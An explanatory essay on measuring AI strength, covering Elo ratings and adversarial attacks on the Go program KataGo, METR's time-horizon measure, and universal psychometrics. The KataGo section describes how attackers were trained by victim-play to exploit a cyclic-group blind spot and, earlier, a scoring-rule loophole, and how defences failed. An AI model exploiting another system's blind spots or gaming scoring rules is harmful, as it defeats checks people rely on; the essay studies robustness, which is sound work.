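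This formula assumes that rating gaps add up. If A is 400 points above B, and B is 400 above C, then A should beat C 99% of the time, even if the two have never met. Researchers need this assumption because the strongest programs rarely play the strongest people. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) used it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* to estimate KataGo's strength. They started from another program, ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four professionals in the world's top 30. They assumed it would beat the best human at least 90% of the time, which put it 400 points above that player's rating of 3,845. They then used results between programs to rate KataGo at about 2,738 without search, the level of a weak professional, and about 4,500 with 512 visits per move.

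Ratings estimated through a long chain of comparisons can be badly wrong. Wang and colleagues also estimated the strength of a copy of AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, which had never played a human. They got 3,813, 3,419 or 3,174, depending on which older program they used to link it to human ratings, and at what setting. The highest rating would put it almost level with the world's best player, and the lowest only in about the top 300.

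### Training a program to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether a program this strong had unnoticed weaknesses, so they trained an attacker solely to beat KataGo. In ordinary self-play, a program plays against itself and learns from both sides' moves. The attacker instead played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, a method they call *victim-play*. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

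The attacker started with random settings, so it would have lost every game against full-strength KataGo and learned little. The researchers began with an early, weak version of KataGo and switched to a stronger one whenever the attacker was winning more than half its games. Later they increased how much KataGo searched before each move.

The researchers' first attacker exploited the scoring rules. KataGo would pass when it seemed far ahead, the attacker would pass too, and the game would end. Under the computer rules in use, the attacker's stray stones kept KataGo from scoring the territory around them. Human players would normally agree that such stones were dead and remove them, so these wins show little about skill at Go. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing early, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

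The researchers repeated the training against the corrected program, and the new attacker found a more serious weakness. The attacker places a small group that looks doomed and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. It then slowly surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. In one game the researchers analysed, KataGo could have saved its stones as late as move 189, with a move that someone who had played for a few months might have found.

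This *cyclic attack* won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, far more search than KataGo needs to beat professionals. Extra search helped KataGo, but slowly, and at ten million visits, which takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

The attacker plays poorly against people. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it. The researchers also put it on a public server for a month, where it played over 2,300 games and ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's grade. Its opening moves are bad, and people anticipate its trap. In these games it predicted its opponents' moves as if it were playing KataGo, although Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of humans would have helped much.

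Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the paper's authors, then studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was the strongest program available on the server, and also won after giving the program nine free stones at the start. With that handicap, a professional would beat virtually any human or machine. The same strategy worked against Leela Zero, a separately trained program.

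### Three attempts to fix it

More training did not remove the weakness, as it should have if the weakness were an ordinary gap in KataGo's training. From December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's practice games from positions containing rings, and the original attacker soon won almost no games. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of its games against the May 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 visits.

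Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was Wu's, which by then had been running for over a year. For the second, they trained KataGo for nine rounds, each against the latest attacker, and trained a new attacker after each round. The third was a different kind of neural network, a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant points on the board directly. KataGo's network combines information from small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suggested that it learns a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, which fails on large rings. The vision transformer won two of three games against professionals.

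New attackers beat all three.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attack | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | "gift" | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | cyclic | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | cyclic | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | cyclic | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | cyclic | 56% |
| After nine rounds | 4,096 | cyclic | 59% |
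| After nine rounds | 65,536 | cyclic | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | cyclic | 78% |

The "gift" attack is the only one in the table that doesn't use a ring. It gets KataGo to needlessly give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating positions stops KataGo from taking a stone back. The other attacks are variations on the original, with different ring sizes and different stones inside the ring. A person would find them all about equally easy to stop.

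The defences did help. One new attacker won 81% of its games against the nine-round program at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack was easy, but someone could always train another. The nine rounds also weakened the program, which lost 66% of its games to the undefended KataGo it had started from, so a programmer who wanted the highest rating against other normal programs would have kept the original.

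*Beyond the Board*, an account of this work by the research group FAR.AI, suggests that self-play may be the cause, since a different kind of network had the same weakness. A program that only plays itself may rarely encounter a ring in danger, and so may never learn to judge one. This is still a guess, because nobody has trained an equally strong program by a very different method and attacked it in the same way.

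### A loop in the results

The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats the best professionals, and the best professionals beat amateurs, who beat the attacker. Results like these are *non-transitive*, and no set of ratings can reproduce them, because the highest-rated player in the loop will still lose regularly to a lower-rated one.

Taken at face value, a 97.3% win rate against KataGo puts the attacker about 620 Elo points above KataGo, and so more than 1,200 points above the best human, but its results against people would give it a beginner's rating. The Elo formula will still produce a single rating for the attacker, but that rating will mostly reflect what proportion of its games were against KataGo rather than people. KataGo's own rating also depends on its mix of opponents. If we added a hundred copies of the attacker to the pool, KataGo's rating would fall a long way even though it was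 playing exactly as before.

Ratings work well when loops are rare. Wang and colleagues cite a 2020 argument by Czarnecki and others that games like Go become more transitive as players improve. This may well be true when all the players are trying to play well, but not when an opponent has been trained to exploit one program.

This is somewhat awkward because Wang and colleagues relied on transitivity to show that KataGo was superhuman. The assumption was probably safe for that purpose, since the programs in their chain had all learned to play Go well in general. A match in July 2026 provided more direct evidence. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's report *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin lost the first game badly, then won the second by 4.5 points and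 the third by 11.5.

Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. Even so, few people in the Go world had expected Shin to win the match, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). In the deciding game, Shin planned to avoid fights and hold on to safe territory, a sensible way to protect a lead that did not involve rings of stones. Three games are too few to measure exactly how far ahead KataGo is. But if the best human needs a head start and much more thinking time to win two games out of three, KataGo is clearly stronger in normal play.

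PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* also described Shin as the first human to defeat KataGo. Pelrine had done so about three years earlier, and had won while giving a version of it nine stones, whereas Shin received two. If handicaps measured a single kind of strength, Pelrine would be at least eleven stones better than the world's top-ranked player, which is absurd. (The two also faced different versions of KataGo, but no plausible improvement in the program would account for a gap like that.)

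### Average case and worst case

People who consider KataGo superhuman can fairly call the cyclic attack a corner case. The rings it relies on rarely arise in normal games, and enthusiasts and professionals used KataGo for years without finding the weakness. The attacker needed about a million training games against an opponent that never changed. Nobody can train that way against a human champion, who would become suspicious after a few strange defeats. Human players may have equally bad blind spots that nobody has had the chance to find.

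This is a good argument that the weakness was hard to discover. It is less convincing now that the attack is public, because Pelrine did not need a million games to use it. A person can also explain the defence to a beginner, while KataGo still lost to new versions of the attack after more than a year of training on examples.

The disagreement is easier to settle if we separate average-case from worst-case performance. *Average-case performance* is how often a player wins against opponents drawn from some pool, and *worst-case performance* is how often it wins against the opponent in a set that is hardest for it. KataGo wins close to 100% of its games against a pool of professionals playing normally. If one opponent in a hundred used the cyclic attack, that average would fall by only about one percentage point. But if the set includes the cyclic attacker, the undefended KataGo's worst-case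 win rate at 4,096 visits is below 3%.

The worst case also depends on which opponents are considered. A perfect player would beat KataGo and every human, so considering all possible opponents wouldn't show which is better. Considering only existing opponents doesn't put people ahead either, because a professional's worst opponent might be KataGo, and the professional would lose almost every game. The cyclic attack seems more damning than those losses because it relies on mistakes that people easily avoid.

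Tseng and colleagues try to capture this with a standard they call *human-robust*. A program fails the standard if an all-knowing observer could hand some of its decisions to a person of ordinary skill who would consistently and deliberately get a much better result, without the benefit of hindsight. None of the defended programs passes, since an amateur would make the right move against these attacks virtually every time. The standard resembles Arbital's condition that no human should be able to think of a better plan than a superintelligence's, but it gives the person a lot of help, because the observer chooses which decisions to hand over. Without that help, an amateur who could overrule KataGo at any time would usually make it play worse.

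If playing each opponent counts as a separate task, KataGo does not outperform even a novice at every task, because the novice does better against the cyclic attacker. Anyone who says that a program outperforms humans at Go therefore has to specify which opponents count and whether they mean average or worst-case performance. Average performance is a reasonable guide for someone who wants a program to review their games, but someone betting money on KataGo against a stranger should consider the worst case, since the stranger may have learned the attack from Wang and colleagues' paper.

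## Measuring difficulty by how long a human takes: METR's time horizon

Go ratings come from games between players, but most work has no opponent. To compare people and AI systems at fixing software, for example, researchers need another way to grade the tasks. The most widely used method is to grade each task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, times professionals on a set of tasks, runs AI models on the same tasks, and works out the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. METR calls this the model's *time horizon*. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who thinks many people first came across the argument for AI's importance through this measure. Some writers now define AGI and superintelligence by amounts of human working time.

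### How METR calculates a horizon

The people METR hires work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, so a slow attempt has less influence than in an ordinary average. If nobody attempts or completes a task, a researcher estimates its length.

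A task also has to be a single piece of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

Each model attempts every task several times, and METR scores each attempt as a success or a failure. METR then fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's success rate against the logarithm of human time. The curve is easiest to understand in terms of odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

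odds of success = (h / t)^β

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. When t equals h, the odds of success are 1, which is a 50% chance.

Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours and a β of ½, so that the odds are the square root of h/t.

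| Human time | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2 | 67% |
| 4 hours | 1 | 50% |
| 16 hours | 1/2 | 33% |
| 64 hours | 1/4 | 20% |

The same model has a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Going from 50% to 80% quadruples the odds of success, which with this β requires a task 16 times shorter. The 99% horizon would be about 1.5 seconds. With a β of 1, the curve is steeper and the 80% horizon would be an hour.

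The invented β is fairly close to real ones. In a March 2026 note on its modelling choices, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, while its 80% horizon was a little over one hour. The claim that a model "can do 12-hour tasks" is therefore incomplete without a success rate.

The time horizon measures how long tasks take humans, not how long the model works on them. When AI agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people.

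### Results, and a shortage of long tasks

Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which tested twelve models released since 2019. According to *Review Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a blogger's account of the paper, OpenAI's GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of 50 minutes. The horizon therefore doubled between ten and eleven times in about six years, or once every seven months.

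In January 2026 METR replaced its original suite of 170 tasks with one of 228, described in *Time Horizon 1.1*. The tasks range from questions that take a few seconds to machine-learning research projects. The number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. But METR had measured human times for only five of those 31, one fewer than in the old suite, and estimated the other 26.

The new tasks raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 minutes to 214 and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. They also cut the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The new doubling time is within the old margin of error, but projections are very sensitive to it. Over two years, horizons grow about 21-fold if they double every 165 days and about 48-fold if they double every 131.

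The larger suite soon became too easy for the best models as well. A METR employee, writing in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, counted 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours (fewer than the 31 in METR's announcement). Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. A curve can't show where a model starts to fail if the model fails few of the suite's tasks. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its graph, it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The next month, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities.

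*You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a critique from outside METR, had called for tasks lasting from 16 hours to five days. It also objected that METR did not test Claude Code or Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. METR does list both among the setups it chooses from.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing an article in The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

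Timing people on tasks this long is expensive. METR has typically collected about four human attempts per task, so a single 40-hour task would need 160 hours of skilled work, and more if some people failed. If the trend continues, models will reach month-long tasks well before anyone has timed many people on them.

### Is a long task for a person a hard task for a machine?

The method assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI, though the March 2026 note calls human time "a very imperfect proxy" for difficulty. In METR's data, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is around its horizon. It always failed at about another third and had mixed results on the rest. If human time determined difficulty, GPT-5 should have had roughly even odds on each task. Human time predicted GPT-5's average success well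 but was a poor predictor of which tasks it would solve.

Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked the assumption across all 228 tasks in the suite. They used results from 26 AI systems to estimate how hard each task is for AI, then compared this difficulty with the time humans take. Human time was a good predictor of difficulty for AI over the full range, from seconds to about 30 hours.

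Between two and 30 minutes, however, the relationship nearly disappeared. A task that takes a person 25 minutes was barely harder for AI, on average, than one that takes three. Raising a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's graph. When Nguyen and Fithian allowed for the flat stretch, their estimates for some models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. Nobody knows whether another flat stretch exists among tasks longer than 30 hours.

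This supports Lewis's (2026) complaint in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units. A doubling of the time horizon need not be the same amount of improvement everywhere on the graph, whereas a rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer.

Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each system without converting it into hours. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. METR's graph may therefore be a good record of how fast AI is improving on this suite, even if the hours on its vertical axis are not quite right.

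The choice of curve also matters and can produce odd results. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails tasks that should be trivial. When METR altered the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it takes longer to drop to 50%, and the suite has no tasks over 30 hours to correct this. The 80% horizon almost doubled, as one would expect when a model passes more tasks.

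A few tasks can also change a model's measured horizon substantially. METR has published about 15% of its suite, and leaving those tasks out cuts Opus 4.6's horizon to just over seven hours. Most of the drop comes from a handful of machine-learning research problems on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate.

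The human times are rough. METR calculates that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The times listed for the longest tasks are probably too high, because a task is more likely to be listed among the longest if its time was overestimated. Correcting for this might reduce Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR is very unsure of the figure.

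### Other kinds of work

A time horizon describes a model's performance on a particular set of tasks, so we should expect it to change when the tasks do. For example, a laptop running a program that calculates digits of pi would have a horizon of years on a suite of calculations like William Shanks's, but no horizon at all on a suite of legal questions.

METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, though the horizons differed. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, which could mean minutes on some and months on others. In some fields the method may not work. Nguyen and Fithian point to an earlier METR study of video understanding, in which the time a task took humans had little to do with whether AI succeeded at it, and to a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found a similar result for a broad range of economically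 relevant tasks. Part of the reason for the video result may be that a person needs two hours to watch a two-hour film, however easy the question about it is.

Even within AI research, the models do worse when answers can't be checked automatically. For the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR had noticed something similar with Mythos 5, which solved software problems that no earlier public model had solved but made poor choices about what to measure in an open-ended research task.

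Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is enormous in practice. He used data released by OpenAI and Google on how well AI does at real work inside the two companies, and compared it with METR-style horizons for the same models. At 80% success, he found that the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's.

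However, Naam's comparison uses horizons that others reconstructed from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rather than horizons METR measured, so some of the gap could come from the conversion. The two kinds of horizon may also count human time differently. METR's professionals are new to the project, and METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knows the code might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner. If a company counts the time its own experienced staff would take, the same task counts as shorter, and the model's horizon is shorter too.

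Still, a factor of 33 is hard to explain entirely this way, and Naam's broader point is consistent with METR's own findings. METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. For example, a colleague might reject code that passes every test.

### People fail long tasks too

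METR bases the length of a task on how long it took the people who completed it, but many people didn't finish. In the 2025 study they gave up, submitted wrong answers or reached an eight-hour limit. The models had no time limit and a generous allowance of text, so they could fail only by submitting a wrong answer. The eight-hour limit also makes longer tasks difficult to time, which may be one reason METR has so few measured times for long tasks.

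Ignoring failed attempts makes people look more capable than they are. Suppose ten engineers attempt a task, four succeed in about eight hours each, and six fail. METR would record an eight-hour task, which doesn't reflect the six failures. A model that succeeds at such tasks half the time gets an eight-hour horizon and sounds worse than an engineer, even though only 40% of these engineers succeeded. If we calculated the engineers' horizon the same way as the model's, it would be shorter than eight hours.

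So a model's horizon could exceed that of every person METR has hired without the model being better at every task, even within the suite. Suppose engineers succeed 40% of the time at each of ten eight-hour tasks. A model that always solves five of them and never solves the other five has a higher average, 50% to 40%, but the engineers do better on the five it never solves. GPT-5 always succeeded on a third of tasks and always failed on another third, which suggests that this pattern is common. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases a system's repeated attempts at a task all had the same result, compared with the roughly 60% they would expect if each attempt were an independent draw from METR's curve.

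The comparison also depends on how much time and help people get. An engineer who fails at a task alone in eight hours might succeed with two weeks or a colleague's help, and most engineers have both at work. A machine that outperforms people working alone under a time limit may therefore not outperform them under normal working conditions.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that counting failed human attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, because the tasks are harder for people than the times from successful attempts suggest. METR's correction for noisy task lengths lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by a similar amount. Nobody has yet shown how the two corrections combine, so a published horizon of 12 hours could plausibly be eight or 17 hours once corrected.

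METR doesn't claim that the horizon measures general intelligence. It says that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do every intellectual task a person can do in two hours, because METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It also denies that an eight-hour horizon would mean AI could automate all jobs. This is a good answer to critics who treat the horizon as a claim about all human work, but it doesn't address the noise and the flat stretch, which are problems within the task suite.

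The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. If every task were half as long as METR thinks, every horizon would halve but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis, while an error in human times as large as the typical difference between people could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

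An error that grows with the length of the task would be more serious. METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger engineers, who would finish them faster than a typical professional. The long tasks would then look too short relative to the easy ones, and METR would have underestimated how fast the horizons are growing. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the public data and has asked METR for the records that would settle it.

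## Attempts to build one difficulty scale for humans, animals and machines

METR can grade a task only after someone has timed a person doing it or estimated how long a person would take. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, has worked since the 1990s on ways to calculate how hard a task is without testing anyone. A scale based on such calculations would give "harder" the same meaning for every test-taker. He and his colleagues call the field *universal psychometrics*, the measurement of mental abilities in humans, other animals, computers and combinations of them. Their most practical scale so far, published in 2025, still uses people as its unit.

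### Why IQ tests do not transfer

An IQ is a position within a group of people. The tester gives the test to a sample of people, then converts each raw score x with the formula

IQ = 100 + 15 × (x − m) / s

where m is the sample's average and s its standard deviation. If the average is 50 correct answers and the standard deviation is 10, someone with 60 correct answers has an IQ of 115. If a later sample averages 55, the same 60 answers earn an IQ of 107.5. This does happen, because raw scores have risen from one generation to the next, by more than many researchers think intelligence has. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, adds that going from 50 to 55 might be a large improvement for an AI system even though it looks small on a scale made for people.

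Machines have no comparable group. *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) calls the idea of an average machine ridiculous, because a programmer can build a machine with any pattern of behaviour, including one that fails the easy questions and gets the hard ones right. The difficulty of a question for "machines" would therefore depend on which machines the tester included.

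In 2003, Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe showed that a program with very narrow abilities could score above the human average of 100 on some IQ tests. The program had about 960 lines of code and a list of 25,143 words, and came out of an undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester. It recognised a few common types of question, such as number series like 3, 5, 9, 17, 33, and its score assumed random guesses on the rest. A person who does well on number series will probably do well on other mental tests too, but this program could do almost nothing else.

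In 2011 Douglas Detterman, the editor of the journal *Intelligence*, proposed giving computers a new set of IQ tests. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo agreed that he could find questions that most people would pass and the 2003 program would fail. But somebody would then improve the program, so he would need new questions. After a few rounds, the test would consist of tasks that machines couldn't yet do, like reading the distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots.

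### Ten human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its tests are based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which human test scores correlate. They cover ten domains, each worth up to 10 percentage points.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
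|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 is the newest model in the table, though OpenAI has since released much stronger ones.

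The total depends heavily on weighting the ten domains equally. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that can't retain anything new should get nine points towards general intelligence for being fast. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that the total is an arithmetic mean and proposes an alternative that rewards coherence across domains. With a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero because they lack long-term memory.

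The list of domains is also based on humans. It leaves out six physical or sensory abilities, including smell and touch, from a standard list of 16, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). Psychologists build such theories by looking for differences between people, so they can easily miss an ability that nearly everyone shares. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo say that ordinary IQ tests do miss some of these abilities, which may be the very ones a machine lacks.

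None of this is a serious problem for a checklist of what an educated adult can do. But the score stops at 100%, so a machine that only just matched the adult in every domain would score the same as one that was far better at everything. A test of superintelligence needs a scale that continues past the human level.

### Calculating the difficulty of a letter series

In 1998 Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado introduced the *C-test*, which asks for the next letter in a series. They calculated the difficulty of each series from the programs that could generate it. For a series x, the measure is

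Kt(x) = the smallest value of [length of program in bits + log₂(number of steps it takes)]

over all programs that print x. This is a version of Kolmogorov complexity, devised by the mathematician Leonid Levin, that also charges for running time. The logarithm makes sense if we imagine finding the program by trying every possible one. Adding a bit to the length doubles the number of programs to try, and doubling the running time doubles the work on each, so both add one to the difficulty.

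One item in the test is a, a, z, c, y, e, x. The answer is g, because the series alternates between two simpler ones. The first, third, fifth and seventh letters go backwards through the alphabet (a, z, y, x), and the others move forward two at a time (a, c, e, g).

To see how the calculation works, suppose a computer has two counters, both starting at a, and only eight instructions, so that each instruction takes three bits. It can print, advance or move back either counter, reset both, or return to the start of the program. This program generates the series:

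1. Print the first counter.
2. Print the second counter.
3. Move the first counter back one letter.
4. Advance the second counter one letter.
5. Advance the second counter one letter.
6. Return to the start.

The program's six instructions take 18 bits. It prints the eighth letter, g, on its 20th step, and log₂ 20 is about 4.3, so the difficulty is about 22.3. The easier series a, d, g, j needs only five instructions (print, advance three times, return to the start) and 21 steps to reach the answer, m, so its difficulty is about 19.4. The published difficulties are 12 and 9 because the real test used a different programming language, which changes the numbers.

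The calculation also explains why m is the right answer. The series a, d, g, j could continue with another a, but a program that produced this would need about 14 instructions on the same computer.

Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado used series with difficulties from 7 to 14. Series below 7 looked trivial to them, and series above 14 looked very hard. People did worse as the calculated difficulty rose, and their results correlated strongly with their scores on IQ tests. The experiment was small and, by Hernández-Orallo's own account, amateurish. Still, it is impressive that a difficulty measure calculated without human data predicted which problems people would find hard.

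The 2003 program could do these problems too, including some of the difficult ones, and it scored slightly better than people overall. The difficulties could still be correct, since a series can be hard to generate from scratch but easy for a program written to look for arithmetic patterns. But a high score on hard items isn't enough to show general intelligence, even when their difficulty is exact.

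### From letter series to any task

A program that generates a letter series also solves it, so the problem and its solution are equally complex. This isn't true of most tasks. A maze can have thousands of irregular passages, but if all its walls connect to the outer one, a person can get out by keeping one hand on the wall. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, therefore measures a task's difficulty by the complexity of its solution. A *policy* is a program that decides what the solver does at each point. The difficulty of a task is the length of the shortest policy whose average score is at least 1 − ε, where 1 is a perfect score and ε is the allowed error.

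The allowed error, ε, can change which policy is good enough to solve a task, and therefore how difficult the task is. Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, discusses Talon, a dolphin in Florida who earned a reward for choosing whichever of two panels had fewer dots. If the dots vary in size, choosing the panel with less ink might be right 80% of the time, while counting is always right. If ε is 25%, measuring the ink is good enough, and the task is as difficult as the program that does it. If ε is 5%, the solver has to count, which takes a longer program. If ε is 50%, tossing a coin is enough. Hernández-Orallo thinks the choice of ε matters little because a tester can always rescale the scores. But the tester then has to choose how to rescale them, and that choice affects the difficulty just as much.

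Nobody can calculate this difficulty for every task. To prove that a policy is the shortest, we have to rule out all the shorter ones, and some of those will still be running whenever we check. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that there is no general method for determining whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

Counting running time as well as program length solves this problem for letter series. Once we have a program with a total of 22.3, any better one must be shorter than 22.3 bits and finish within about five million steps, so we can try them all. Critics quoted by Hernández-Orallo object that calculating the complexity of one 15-symbol program for the C-test meant running more than two trillion programs. He replies that test designers only have to do this once, and that a few well-chosen questions are better than thousands of useless ones. This is reasonable for letter series, but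 trying every policy would be impractical, because there are about 10⁶⁰ possible policies of 200 bits, which is the length of only 25 characters of ordinary text.

A more basic problem is that real solvers don't start from nothing. A program that translates English into Spanish has to include two vocabularies and a lot of grammar, so by this measure translation is very difficult. But someone who already speaks both languages can start at once. Many animals choose the larger pile of peanuts without any training, which Hernández-Orallo attributes to their evolutionary history. Evolution has already done the search for them, much as training has for a language model. We could measure difficulty from what each solver already knows, but then the same task would have a different difficulty for each solver, which the scale was meant to avoid.

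Judging the difficulty of a single question is even harder. Sorting the letters "gabcdef" looks easier than sorting "gdaefcb", because only one letter is out of place. But the shortest policy for either question alone may be to memorise the answer. Hernández-Orallo argues that we can compare the two only as examples of a larger task, by considering the various ways of sorting and how much work each would take.

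Under this definition, a policy that is L bits long must fail every task with a difficulty above L, because if it succeeded, the difficulty would be L or less. No finite machine can therefore do every task. (If difficulty also includes running time, the proof requires a time limit on the test.) Defining superintelligence as outperforming humans at all tasks can still make sense, because it only compares the machine with humans.

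### Capability and generality

If every solver fails beyond some level of difficulty, we can measure both how high that level is and how reliably the solver succeeds below it. Universal psychometrics has had a separate measure for each since 2021. *Capability* is the area under a graph of the solver's success rate against difficulty. *Generality* is how closely that graph resembles a step, with success at everything up to some level and failure at everything above it.

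If C is a solver's capability and D is the average difficulty of its successes, with each level of difficulty weighted equally, then its *spread* is √(C × (2D − C)). Its generality is 1 divided by the spread. Here are three imaginary solvers on tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10.

| Tasks solved | Capability | Average difficulty of successes | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| All those up to 5, none above | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
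| Half of those at every level | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| None of those up to 5, all those above | 5 | 7.5 | 7.1 |

All three would have the same average score on a test with equal numbers of tasks at each level. The first has infinite generality, because it never fails a task easier than one it can do. The third would be a very strange mind, though a programmer could easily build it.

This measure avoids the problem of counting "virtually all" domains, since it doesn't require dividing mental work into domains. It also shows that a single ranking would be justified if all solvers had perfect generality, because a more capable solver could then do everything a less capable one could, and so would dominate it without any choice of weights. Superintelligence would then mean being more capable than the most capable human.

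When researchers applied measures of capability and generality to letter series, two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions had high capability but were less general than most of the 48 people who had taken the C-test. The programs could solve some difficult series but failed at simpler ones with a different kind of pattern.

The measures also depend on how we define difficulty. In another comparison, 419 programs sorted iris flowers into three species. A neural network was the most capable program when a flower's difficulty was the proportion of its ten most similar flowers that belonged to another species. For the same flowers and answers, a linear statistical method was the most capable when difficulty was the number of yes-or-no decisions needed to classify the flower in a decision tree.

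### Giving the same test to a bat, a child and a program

Putting a bat, a child and a program on one graph requires giving them all the same test. A child can look at Talon's panels, but a bat in the dark would need something it could detect by echo, such as two boards with different numbers of pegs. A program might receive an image file or a list of numbers. In *On the universality of cognitive tests*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013) argue that the task must stay exactly the same while the *interface*, which is how the solver receives the task and responds to it, changes to suit each solver. A fair interface should neither add information about the task nor hide any.

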